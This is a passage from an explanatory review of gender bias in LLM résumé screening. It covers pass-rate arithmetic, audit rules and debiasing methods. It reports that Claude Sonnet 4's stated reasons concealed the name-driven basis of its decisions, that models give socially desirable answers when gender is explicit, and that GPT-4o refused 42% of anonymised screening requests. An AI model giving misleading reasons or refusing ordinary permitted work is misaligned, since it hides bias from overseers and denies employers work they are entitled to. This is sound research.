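Wang, Shen and Thaler looked for an explanation in the training data of OLMo 3, which its developer publishes in full. Among 110,295 safety-related examples, 5.8% mentioned gender and 4.6% mentioned disability. Examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender. This fits the results for disability, but not those for race. Such examples were slightly more common for race than for gender, yet post-training helped women more than Black candidates across the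 ten pairs. With only three groups to compare, it is hard to conclude much.

The researchers also changed one candidate's stated gender from male to female and used the models' internal activity to measure how far this moved them towards choosing that candidate. In the largest OLMo 3 model, post-training increased this shift, mainly in the later stages of processing. This result helps locate the increase inside the model but doesn't identify the training examples that produced it.

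Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed a smaller OLMo 3 model through three stages of post-training. The first stage trains the model on example answers, the second on pairs of better and worse answers, and the third on tasks whose answers a program can check. The researchers asked the model for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. Compared with the original model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. The margins of error overlap widely, so only the first increase is clear.

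Multiplying the odds changes the share of women more in some occupations than in others. If the original model made 30% of the workers in a job women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise the share to 57%. If it made 1% of carpenters women, the share would rise only to 3%. The stereotypes therefore remained even as the number of women grew. Word counts don't explain the shift. In the data for the first stage, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations concerned men. These results are for stories, which can change without any change in ratings.

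### A smaller shift with names

A second comparison of models before and after post-training found a weaker effect on hiring. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten pairs of models on 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. Each model chose which of two candidates to call back, with gender signalled by name. Post-training moved callback rates towards women by 1.1 percentage points. Over half of that shift came from Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3, in which the advantage for women rose from 3.3 to 9.8 points. Without that model, the shift was 0.5 points, still statistically significant.

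Bone and colleagues found a larger and more consistent effect for age. Post-training lowered callbacks for older candidates by 3.6 points on average, with declines in eight of the ten models.

The different gender signals may explain why this shift towards women was smaller than the 2.5 points that Wang, Shen and Thaler found. Their résumés stated gender outright, in a block that also listed race and disability, so a model could easily tell that the information was sensitive. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) suggests that instruction-tuned models may have learned to give socially acceptable answers when they notice that a question concerns a protected group. In its experiments with short descriptions of people, these models judged marginalised groups more favourably, unlike human participants, but negative biases persisted in less explicit tasks.

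This would also fit Gerszberg and colleagues' finding that pronouns produced a wider gap in qualification ratings than names did. But the two before-and-after studies used different models, jobs and résumés as well as different signals, so their results can't show how much the signal mattered.

### A preference or a guess?

Economists distinguish two reasons why an employer might treat equally qualified men and women differently. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker described in 1957, the employer simply prefers one gender. In statistical discrimination, a theory that Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed in the early 1970s, the employer has limited information about each applicant and uses gender to guess what it doesn't know.

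A simple version of the theory puts both into one formula:

gap = t + (1 − λ) × (μF − μM)

Here t is the preference for women as such, and μF and μM are the average abilities the employer expects of women and men. λ measures how informative the résumé is about ability, from 0 for a blank page to 1 for a complete record. Suppose t is 0.05 and the employer expects women to be better by 0.2 points on average. The gap is then 0.15 for a thin résumé with λ = 0.5 and 0.07 for a detailed one with λ = 0.9. Because a more informative résumé reduces the effect of the expected difference in ability but leaves the preference unchanged, researchers can try to separate the two by changing how much of the résumé the model sees.

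*JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models that newer ones have since replaced. The study took 300 real résumés, 100 each from healthcare, finance and construction, and added "Gender: Male", "Gender: Female" or nothing. Worldwide, women are about 65% of workers in healthcare, 42% in finance and 22% in construction. The table shows the gender gaps in the models' scores, on a scale from 0 to 10.

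| Model | Healthcare | Finance | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +0.35 | +0.32 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4 | +0.21 | +0.15 | +0.08 |
| GPT-4o | +0.38 | +0.30 | +0.33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.00 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +0.33 | +0.39 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.08 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | +0.15 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Mistral Large | +0.16 | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +0.36 | +0.21 | −0.05 |
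| Claude 3 Sonnet | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.03 |
| **Average** | **+0.22** | **+0.17** | **+0.09** |

The average preference for women shrinks as the share of women in an industry falls, but it stays positive. This is again a shifted slope, although three industries are weak evidence for a trend. Among individual models, GPT-4o's preference for women was nearly as large in construction as in healthcare, while Claude 3 Haiku's disappeared in construction.

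Similar gender gaps can come from higher scores for women or lower scores for men. In healthcare, GPT-4o gave résumés 7.87 when no gender was stated, 7.91 for men and 8.29 for women, so most of the gap came from higher scores for women. GPT-3.5 gave 8.22, 7.93 and 8.28, so its gap came mainly from lower scores for men. This comparison assumes that each model treats a résumé with no stated gender as neutral.

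To test for statistical discrimination, the researchers randomly cut each résumé to about 10%, 40% and 60% of its content and had the models score the shorter versions too. They ranked the male, female and neutral versions of each résumé by score, with 1 as the best rank, and subtracted the woman's rank from the man's. They then fitted this line for each model:

rank gap = α + β × log(number of words)

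If β is zero, the gap doesn't depend on how much the model knows about the candidate, and the researchers call the bias taste-based. They found a significant β only in Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet, and concluded that the bias in the other eight models was taste-based.

That conclusion is too strong. Correcting for about 100 tests lowered the significance threshold to 0.0005, and a model that misses it could still have a real effect. GPT-4o's p-value was 0.0012, and six of the ten models had p-values below 0.05. In the fitted lines, Claude 3 Sonnet's rank gap falls from 0.25 with a 100-word résumé to 0.10 with 1,000 words, as expected if the model were guessing, while GPT-4o's rises from 0.37 to 0.52. The gap shrinks with length in three of the six models and grows in the other three, so résumé length seems to matter in several models, but not in a consistent direction.

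JobFair also treats α as the taste-based part of the bias, which misreads the equation. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so α is the predicted gap for a one-word résumé. Taste-based bias is the gap that should remain when the résumé is very detailed. For Llama 3 8B, α is −0.165, and the paper reports a taste-based bias against women. But the same equation predicts a gap of +0.05 in favour of women at 300 words, and a gap in favour of men only below about 74 words.

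Wang, Shen and Thaler tested the effect of missing information in a different way, by including candidates whose résumés lacked both work experience and the skills it would have shown. Among these candidates, post-trained models chose the woman over an equally qualified man about 52.4% of the time, compared with 53.4% when the candidates had experience. In terms of the formula, this suggests a preference for women as such, partly offset by a lower guess about what a woman's résumé leaves out. The test doesn't isolate the effect of missing information, because a candidate with no experience is also a weaker candidate.

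The models also gave more weight to skill when the candidate was a woman. Among white candidates without a disability, the same increase in skill raised a woman's log odds of selection about two thirds more than it raised a man's. Some human evaluators do something similar when they assume that a woman needed more ability than a man to earn the same credentials. The experiment doesn't show whether the models make that inference or simply favor women more when the résumé is strong.

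### Stereotypes learned from feedback

Models can also form stereotypes that were not in their training data. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The model fills 40 jobs in an imaginary city, choosing each time among applicants from four invented groups. After each choice it learns whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, so the groups do not differ.

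If the first Tufa hired as a doctor succeeds, the model has some evidence for Tufa doctors and none for the other groups, so it hires another Tufa, who will probably succeed too. It therefore gets no evidence that a Weki would have done equally well. Any choice succeeds 90% of the time, so continuing to hire Tufas doesn't lower its success rate.

The researchers sorted the jobs into four types and measured how unevenly each group was spread across them:

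stratification = 2 − average of H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of a group's hires in each type of job. The result is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly across the types and 2 if each group's hires are all in one type. Random hiring scored 0.25, human players 0.84, and the leading models 1.39 on average. A score of 0.84 corresponds to about three quarters of each group's hires being in one type of job, and 1.39 to about 90%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 1.83. The pairing of groups with jobs generally changed from one game to the next, so it came mostly from chance early successes rather than the sound of the names.

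Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strictly than older ones. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion that better models infer more precisely from past results, and so have less reason to try anything else.

Wu and colleagues then changed the game to try to reduce the sorting. Raising the temperature made little difference, and asking the model to be fair helped only sometimes. The most effective change was a bonus for variety, which shrank each time the model hired from the same group for the same type of job. With the bonus, almost every model spread the groups more evenly than random hiring would. In a similar game about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education reduced sorting by ethnic group more than adding hair colour and tattoo shape did. The theory of statistical discrimination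 would predict this, because a model with relevant information about a person has less need to guess from their group.

This process can't explain the gender gaps in rating experiments, where each request starts afresh and the model gets no information about how a candidate performed. It could affect a hiring agent that keeps records of its past hires. The experiment used invented groups, so it doesn't show whether such an agent would develop new stereotypes about men and women.

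### Which explanations have been tested by intervention

An explanation has stronger support if researchers changed the supposed cause and the gap changed with it than if they only found a correlation across models. For example, Gao and colleagues found that models that favored women more also tended to favor Black candidates more, and suggested that post-training had produced both preferences. But the models came from different developers and differed in many other ways.

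| Explanation | Intervention | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training shifts ratings towards women | Same models tested before and after post-training | Supported, but the size varies and the responsible part is unknown |
| Training against bias overshoots | None that changed only the bias-related examples | Consistent with the data |
| Associations learned from text create the slope | None that changed the text | Consistent with the slope in models before post-training |
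| Models use gender to guess missing information | Parts of the résumé removed | Mixed results |
| Models give socially acceptable answers when gender is explicit | Names and stated gender compared, but not before and after post-training in the same study | Consistent with the data |
| Feedback creates new stereotypes | Random outcomes for invented groups, then changes to rewards and information | Supported for invented groups, untested for gender |

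## How much can a small gap change who is shortlisted?

A gender gap in scores affects a candidate's chances only if it moves them across a cut-off. A small gap can matter a lot when the cut-off is strict. For example, if a model scores women 0.1 points lower than men on a five-point scale and the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, women can be about 30% less likely than men to get an interview.

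### From a score gap to a selection gap

Suppose 500 women and 500 men with equally good records apply for an engineering job. The model's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Men average 3.5 and women 3.4. This gap is as large as the largest that Wen and colleagues found for GPT-4o in any occupation when they changed the names. The pass rates follow in four steps:

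1. Find the cut-off. A score of 4.094 passes 10% of all 1,000 applicants.
2. Measure how far the cut-off is above each average, in standard deviations. For women it is (4.094 − 3.4)/0.5 = 1.388, and for men (4.094 − 3.5)/0.5 = 1.188.
3. Find the share of a normal curve beyond each distance. This gives 8.26% of women and 11.74% of men.
4. Divide the lower pass rate by the higher one. The impact ratio is 8.26/11.74 = 0.70.

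The employer would interview about 59 men and 41 women. The next table repeats the calculation for other cut-offs.

| Share of applicants who pass | Men passing (%) | Women passing (%) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Top 10% | 11.74 | 8.26 | 0.70 |
| Top 50% | 53.98 | 46.02 | 0.85 |
| Top 90% | 91.74 | 88.26 | 0.96 |

The difference in percentage points is largest when half the applicants pass, because that is where most scores are. But the impact ratio gets worse as the cut-off gets stricter. A good approximation is

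impact ratio ≈ exp(−d × φ(z)/p)

where d is the size of the gap in standard deviations, p is the share who pass, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off. The fraction φ(z)/p is about 0.80 when half pass and 1.75 when a tenth pass, so the same gap does more than twice as much damage on this scale.

The impact ratio depends on the spread of scores as much as on the gap. If the standard deviation were 1 point instead of 0.5, the ratio for the top 10% would be 0.84. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and the average gap of +0.013 in Wen and colleagues' data for GPT-4o, it would be 0.96, and men would have the lower pass rate.

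In the example, the gap changes the result only for women who score less than 0.1 points below the cut-off, three or four in every hundred. Other small changes can rearrange a shortlist too. *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment* (Pappalardo, 2026) used language models to rewrite real résumés to suit a job posting, and ranked them by similarity to the posting. A single rewrite replaced more than half of the top five in a pool of 20.

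### Coarse scores and ties

Most models in these experiments give whole-number scores, so many candidates tie. The average gap then says little about pass rates, because it doesn't show which scores changed. Suppose two models each rate 100 men and 100 women, and both have a gap of −0.1:

| Candidates | Score of 5 | Score of 4 | Score of 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, either model | 20 | 60 | 20 | 4.0 |
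| Women, model A | 20 | 50 | 30 | 3.9 |
| Women, model B | 10 | 70 | 20 | 3.9 |

If the employer interviews only candidates rated 5, model A has an impact ratio of 1 and model B has a ratio of 0.50. If the employer interviews everyone rated 4 or higher, model A's ratio is 0.88 and model B's is 1.

Neither model can pick out exactly the top 10%. Model A gave 40 candidates a 5, so an employer with 20 interview slots has to break the tie. Drawing lots would keep the pass rates equal on average. Asking the model to compare the tied candidates could introduce a gender preference too small to show in the scores.

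When a model answers yes or no, it applies an internal cut-off that the wording of the prompt can move. Gerszberg and colleagues found that asking models for a reason made them less likely to hire candidates, by 15% with ordinary names and 26% with pronouns. An audit that uses one prompt may therefore test a different cut-off from the employer's.

### The simulated first screen

In a simulation in the PNAS study, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screen in occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs. The simulation used the models' scores, not employers' decisions, to determine who passed. Like the score gap, this difference may partly reflect how the models had worded the résumés.

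Antipov reports the 4.8-point difference in pass rates but not the cut-off. The impact ratio, women's pass rate divided by men's, depends on how many candidates passed. It would be 0.90 if 50% of men and 45.2% of women passed, but 0.52 if 10% of men and 5.2% of women did. It would be below 0.8 whenever fewer than 24% of men passed.

As a rough check, if scores follow a normal curve, a 4.8-point difference in pass rates would require a score gap of about 0.12 standard deviations if half the candidates passed, or 0.28 if a tenth did. The largest gaps in the Texas teaching study were about 0.2, so a 4.8-point difference is realistic.

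Carlos Carrasco Farré told SMC España that the effect matters less for its size than for the number of applications a model can process. Among 10,000 women applying for such jobs, a difference of 4.8 percentage points would mean 480 fewer passing the first screen.

### What official audits measure

US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths guideline in 1978. It treats a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disproportionately excludes that group. The guideline is a rule of thumb, so a smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if there were few applicants.

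In the worked example, the same model fails the guideline when the top 10% pass and meets it when the top 50% pass. Some of the measured gaps are also close to the line:

- The pass rates that Cruz and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's scores in Mexico give an impact ratio of 0.79, with men selected less often. The employers' callbacks in the original audit give 0.82.
- Claude 3 Haiku's yes-or-no decisions in the test by Gao and colleagues also give a ratio of about 0.79, again with men selected less often.
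- Gerszberg and colleagues' combined hiring result corresponds to a ratio of 0.87, also in women's favour. But with one prompt, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was up to three times as likely to hire women, which corresponds to 0.33.

New York City's Local Law 144 also uses the impact ratio. It requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools and publication of the results, but sets no minimum ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each share by the highest share.

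This amounts to testing the top 50%, whatever cut-off the employer uses. The model in the worked example would get a ratio of 0.85 in the audit, even if the employer interviewed only the top 10% and the real ratio was 0.70. Ties can distort the result further. For models A and B the median is 4, so only candidates rated 5 are above it. Model B would get a ratio of 0.50 even if the employer interviewed everyone rated 4 or higher and women and men passed equally often.

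### How a pooled audit can hide two gaps

Opposite gaps can cancel out in pass rates as they do in average scores. Suppose an auditor combines applications for two jobs:

| Job | Men passing | Women passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 108 of 900 (12%) | 8 of 100 (8%) | 0.67 |
| Nurse | 8 of 100 (8%) | 108 of 900 (12%) | 0.67 |
| Both | 116 of 1,000 (11.6%) | 116 of 1,000 (11.6%) | 1.00 |

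The tool fails the four-fifths guideline in each job but gets a perfect score overall.

Pooling occupations can also produce a gap that exists in none of them. Suppose 10% of engineers and 20% of nurses passed, regardless of gender. If 90% of the men were engineers and 90% of the women were nurses, the combined pass rates would be 11% for men and 19% for women. The impact ratio would be 0.58, only because a larger share of the women had applied for the job with the higher pass rate.

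Real hiring data show that pooling results across positions can hide adverse impact, though this evidence concerns race, not gender. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million applications to 156 employers, all assessed by one vendor's algorithms. Earlier research had pooled the vendor's data and found minimal adverse impact. The 2026 study analysed each position separately and found that 25.87% of applications from Black candidates and 14.74% of those from Asian candidates went to positions with adverse impact against their group.

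### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems for recruitment as high-risk, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. As of December 2026, the main obligations for these systems do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*) to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

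Some later news coverage still gives the old date. The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026), published a month after the amendment took effect, says employers have had to comply since August. It lists regular checks for bias, technical records and human involvement in hiring decisions among the obligations. The Act sets no maximum gender gap or minimum impact ratio, so a company that checked for bias would still have to decide what level was unacceptable.

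### After the score

The rating experiments stop before a person reviews the candidates, so they don't show how much of a gap remains after that review. A recruiter who sees only the shortlist can't do much to correct the gap. In the worked example, about 17 women miss the cut-off but would have passed with scores 0.1 points higher, and the recruiter never sees their applications. If the recruiter then picks the same share of the shortlisted women and men, the impact ratio stays at 0.70.

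A recruiter who sees every application with its score can more easily disagree with the model, but may also have biases. In a 2024 paper on field experiments in recruitment, Avery and co-authors found that evaluators rated women lower than men, and that showing them an AI tool's scores closed the gap. They calculated that the tool would have to be substantially biased against women to leave less gender diversity than hiring without AI. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, found several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments that were absent from the AI's. A model with a small gender gap could therefore treat women better than the process it replaces, depending on the job and the recruiters.

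The effect over a whole job search is also unknown. Suppose a woman and a man each apply for ten jobs with the pass rates in the example. If the ten decisions are independent, the woman has a 42% chance of failing every screen and the man has a 29% chance. If every employer uses the same model and it gives each candidate the same result every time, those chances rise to 92% and 88%. The gender gap is smaller in the second case, but far more people of both genders get no interviews. Bommasani and colleagues found that candidates whose applications went through the same vendor were rejected by every employer they applied to more often than they would be if the decisions were independent.

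The largest gap in the evidence concerns actual hires. Bot Mutiny points out that the PNAS experiments did not follow real recruitment or measure lost wages. To do so, researchers would need the model's scores, the employer's cut-off and the final decisions for the same applicants. Employers and vendors hold those records, and Bommasani and colleagues say theirs is the only group to have independently studied deployed hiring algorithms at scale.

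## Can instructions or removing gender signals close the gap?

Telling a model to ignore gender usually leaves much of the gap in place. Removing the candidate's name works better, but only if nothing else in the résumé reveals gender. Researchers have also narrowed gaps by changing a model's internal calculations, but employers can do this only with models they can run and modify themselves.

### The same correction in different occupations

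A remedy that narrows the gap in one occupation can widen it in another. In the PNAS study of 98 occupations, women scored about 2.7% lower than men in jobs with very few women and about 2.7% higher in jobs held mostly by women. The table shows how four approaches would affect those gaps, assuming equal numbers of candidates in each group of jobs.

| Approach | Gap in jobs with few women | Gap in jobs held mostly by women | Average gap |
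|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −2.7% | +2.7% | 0 |
| Raise every woman's score by 2.7% | 0 | +5.4% | +2.7% |
| Halve the effect of gender | −1.35% | +1.35% | 0 |
| Remove the effect of gender | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising every woman's score by the same amount closes one gap and doubles the other. In the straight line used earlier, gap = a + b × (s − 0.5), this correction changes a but not the slope b. The average gap can't be used to tell whether the employer has removed the effect of gender or done nothing, because it is zero in both cases.

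The problem also arises with a model that generally favours women. GPT-4o's gaps in the six Mexican jobs that Cruz and colleagues tested averaged +0.13 points. If an employer subtracted 0.13 from every woman's score, the gap for nurses would shrink from +0.25 to +0.12. But the gap for truck drivers would grow from −0.04 to −0.17, and the small advantage for female developers would become a disadvantage. A separate correction for each job would avoid this, but the employer would have to estimate every gap accurately, and do so again whenever the model changed.

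### Asking for neutrality

The PNAS researchers tried two instructions. According to Antipov, asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing, while telling them to prefer women inflated women's scores in every occupation. Carlos Carrasco Farré told SMC España that the instruction to prefer women moved scores by more than 20%. He considers this important because, in his experience, many companies rely on instructions to correct bias.

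If the shift were 20% in every job, the gap would go from −2.7% to about +17% in the most male-dominated occupations, and from +2.7% to about +23% in the most female-dominated ones. The instruction would remove a small penalty for women in some occupations but create a large one for men in all of them, and the difference between occupations would remain.

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested a more detailed instruction to be neutral on Japanese résumés. They told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements. The table gives the standardised gap, d_z, with and without this instruction.

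| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.383 | +0.287 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.310 | +0.242 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.153 | +0.081 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.072 | +0.125 |

With the instruction, the gap shrank in three of these models and grew in Llama. Women still had a significant advantage in Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the gap started at +0.343. Llama's gap was significant only with the instruction, but that doesn't show that the instruction widened it, because all four changes are smaller than their margins of error (about 0.11 each, if we treat the two sets of scores as independent).

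With the instruction, the average gap across the five models fell from 0.162 to 0.137 points on the ten-point scale. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the change at −0.023 points, with a 95% interval from −0.068 to +0.021. The instruction may have removed up to about 40% of the gap or widened it slightly, but it almost certainly didn't close it. The researchers tested only one wording and don't report its effect separately for nurses, doctors, secretaries and finance managers.

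The wording of the instruction seems to matter. Karvonen and Marks used four instructions in their 2025 experiments on résumés for IT jobs. One was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another warned against favouring any group, including historically disadvantaged ones. A third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the last was a long statement about equal treatment. The table shows the gender gap in interview rates, in percentage points, when the prompt also included a description of Meta's company culture.

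| Model | Legal reminder | Warning against favouring any group | Check for assumptions | Long statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +7.9 | +4.6 | +7.9 | +4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +9.6 | +3.8 | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.4 | +5.8 | −0.4 | +4.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.1 | +4.1 | +11.3 | +3.7 |

The long statement left the smallest gap in three of the models, but Gemini's gap was smaller with the legal reminder. Claude's gap was largest with that same reminder, so an employer can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another. Every prompt included one of the four instructions, so the experiment measured the gap that remained but can't show how much any instruction reduced it.

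Even without the company description, the instructions did not fully close GPT-4o's gender gap, which still averaged +3.9 points. Karvonen and Marks describe the remaining bias in these simple prompts as near zero, but that fits the other models better than GPT-4o.

### Asking for reasons

Another possible remedy is to make the model explain its decision. Gerszberg and colleagues tested this on models from 2023 and 2024, along with an instruction to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. They tried the two changes separately and together. None of these prompts consistently reduced bias, though they worked best on pay recommendations, where men had the advantage. The researchers counted a prompt as successful if it lowered a bias measure based on p-values, so their success rates don't measure how much the gaps shrank.

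The widest gaps they report, including the threefold preference for women in one Llama 2 model's hiring decisions, came from prompts designed to reduce bias. When the prompt included the diversity statement, Mistral offered women in consulting 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. These results don't prove that the prompts made the models more biased, because three of the four versions of each question included a remedy, and the largest gap would probably fall in one of those three even if the remedies had no effect.

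Asking for reasons also made the models stricter. When the prompt already contained the diversity statement, the request for reasons lowered hiring by 40% for candidates with ordinary names and by 34% for those with pronouns. Stricter hiring alone can widen a gap, as in the shortlist example. Suppose a model's assessments of women average 0.3 standard deviations higher than its assessments of men. If it hires half the candidates, women are 1.27 times as likely as men to be hired. If it hires 40% fewer candidates, women are 1.42 times as likely. This effect could account for part of Llama's threefold difference, but not most of it.

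Karvonen and Marks found that asking for a sentence or two of reasoning narrowed the gender gap, but this stopped helping when they made the job more competitive. The next table shows gender gaps averaged over their four instructions, again with Meta's company description.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | +6.1 | +2.6 |
| Give reasons first | +3.8 | +1.0 |
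| Give reasons first, accept only the top 10% | +7.8 | +7.7 |

With one of the instructions and the top-10% rule, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of women and 6.3% of men.

Recruiters also can't rely on the model's written reasons to reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when they changed the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. For one IT specialist with a military background, the model recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams, writing that the candidate's skills would transfer to a private company, but rejected the candidate when the name was Todd Baker, citing a lack of experience with modern technology companies. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, and the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared.

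### Removing names and pronouns

If two applications differ only in the name, they are identical without it, and any remaining difference in their ratings is random. Deleting the name therefore closes the gap in every occupation, whether the model had rated men or women higher.

Hoffstedde and colleagues used OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a program that detects personal information, to replace every candidate's name with a placeholder. In the four models they could analyse, the advantage for women, initially 0.139 points, fell by 0.135 points. This result was almost inevitable, because the name was the only difference between the male and female versions. It confirms that the name caused the gap in this experiment, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on real applications, which contain other signs of gender.

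The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder. An employer would have to assess those candidates another way. The gap in the other 58% of requests could also be misleading if the refusals were not random. A neutral label such as "Candidate A" might avoid the refusals, but in direct comparisons an employer would need to alternate the labels, because Rozado found that some models favour "Candidate A" over "Candidate B".

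Deleting a candidate's name leaves other details that can reveal gender, such as pronouns, titles and entries like "captain, women's rugby team". The employer could shorten that entry to "captain, rugby team", which removes the gender but keeps the evidence of leadership that would be lost by deleting the whole line. Other signals, such as a degree from a women's college, are harder to separate from the candidate's record.

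Rozado recommends masking demographic information but still monitoring results for each group. To do both, an employer has to record applicants' gender separately and keep it out of the model's input.

### Clues in the wording

Removing names can't close a gap that comes from the rest of the text. In the earlier example of the engineer's résumé, the stated gender and the wording each lowered the woman's rating by one point. Deleting the name and pronouns would restore only the point lost to the stated gender.

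Such differences in wording can be easy to detect. The PNAS researchers' program correctly identified the assigned gender of 81% of the résumés without names or pronouns. Guessing would have been right about half the time, because they had assigned gender at random.

A model that scores résumés might not notice or use the same clues. The researchers trained their program specifically to identify gender, whereas the scoring model has a different task. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much could remain in a bad case. Suppose a scoring model guesses gender correctly 81% of the time and responds to its guess as strongly as it would to a stated gender. It will treat 81% of women and 19% of men as women, so the remaining gap will be

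(0.81 − 0.19) × original gap = 0.62 × original gap

A gap of 0.10 points would shrink to about 0.06. If the model guessed less accurately or relied less on its guess, less of the gap would remain. Any direct effect of the wording on the score would be additional.

The 81% figure applies to résumés that models wrote after researchers told them the candidate's gender. As Bot Mutiny points out, it doesn't measure how accurately an employer could identify real applicants' gender. Real applicants may leave fewer clues in their choice of adjectives but more in their careers and activities. In the Texas teaching applications, which real people wrote, removing obvious signals barely reduced a simple program's ability to predict gender.

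The finding matters most for applicants who use a model to write their résumés. Supplying details of education and experience reduced the differences in wording. Applicants could also leave out their name and gender until the draft is finished, so that the model has fewer gender cues that could affect its wording. The PNAS results suggest this could help, but the experiment did not test it.

### Changing the model's internal calculations

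Karvonen and Marks tried to stop models from using gender at all, including when it appeared only indirectly. As a model processes text, it represents each word or fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list in a series of layers. Some concepts correspond to a direction in these lists, much as differences between older word embeddings could represent gender. The researchers located the gender direction and neutralised it in four steps:

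1. They gave the model short invented cases, such as hiring and credit decisions, about men and about women. For each layer, they calculated the average activations for each gender.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number by its usual variation. After rescaling the result to a length of 1, they had the gender direction, u.
3. They measured where the male and female averages fell along this direction and took the midpoint, b.
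4. When the model assessed a résumé, they moved every activation, v, to the midpoint along the gender direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u is the activation's position along the gender direction. If the male average is 2 and the female average is 6, the midpoint is 4, so an activation at 5.5 moves back by 1.5. Its components at right angles to the gender direction stay the same. The researchers did the same for race, in every layer and at every position in the text. They used the midpoint because setting the value to zero had left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

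They tested the method on four models with public weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The table shows the gender gap in interview rates, in percentage points, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions.

| Model | Meta, before | Meta, after | General Motors and top 10%, before | General Motors and top 10%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | +6.8 | +2.4 | +3.5 | +0.7 |
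| Gemma 2 27B | +0.3 | −0.5 | +3.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +2.6 | +0.7 | +3.5 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2.0 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +0.9 |

The edit brought the average gap closer to zero in seven of the eight cases. The exception was Gemma 2 with the Meta description, which had almost no gap before the edit. Karvonen and Marks's finding that bias always fell below 2.5% holds only for averages over the four instructions. For Gemma 3 12B with the Meta description, the four gaps were +0.5, 0, +5.4 and −3.2, which average +0.7. With the instruction to check for assumptions, the edit widened the gap from +3.6 to +5.4. Each interview rate comes from only about 220 decisions, so chance probably explains some of this variation.

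The method may also work on signals that remain after names are removed. When a résumé listed membership of a college's alumni network, Mistral favoured candidates from historically Black colleges by 7.6 points on average before the edit, and candidates from the other colleges by 1.0 point after it. The researchers had found the race direction using explicit statements and names in the invented cases, rather than college affiliations. They did not run a similar test for gender, for instance with a women's college.

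The edit slightly lowered the models' general performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, Mistral's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% and Gemma 2's from 75.7% to 75.2%. Gemma 3 27B lost 1.1 points and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7.

The edit also changed how many candidates some models accepted. With the Meta description, Gemma 3 12B accepted 52% of men and 55% of women before the edit, and about 67% of both after it. Equal treatment alone would not explain a rate well above the earlier rate for either gender, and higher than the 59% for candidates with Black names, the group the model had favoured most. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but the edit must have affected something else in the model's assessment. An employer would need to check whether the model could still distinguish strong candidates from weak ones.

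In principle, neutralising gender should work in every occupation, because it removes the information behind both the general preference and the differences between jobs. The evidence covers only IT résumés, on which the models mostly favoured women, so it doesn't show whether the edit would also remove a preference for men among engineers or truck drivers. The edit also targets only the candidate's gender. Karvonen and Marks note that an edited model might still associate nursing with caregiving, so it could still reward wording that fits a job's stereotype.

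Employers that use GPT, Claude or Gemini through an online service can't edit the model's activations. They would have to ask the developer to do it or switch to a model with public weights.
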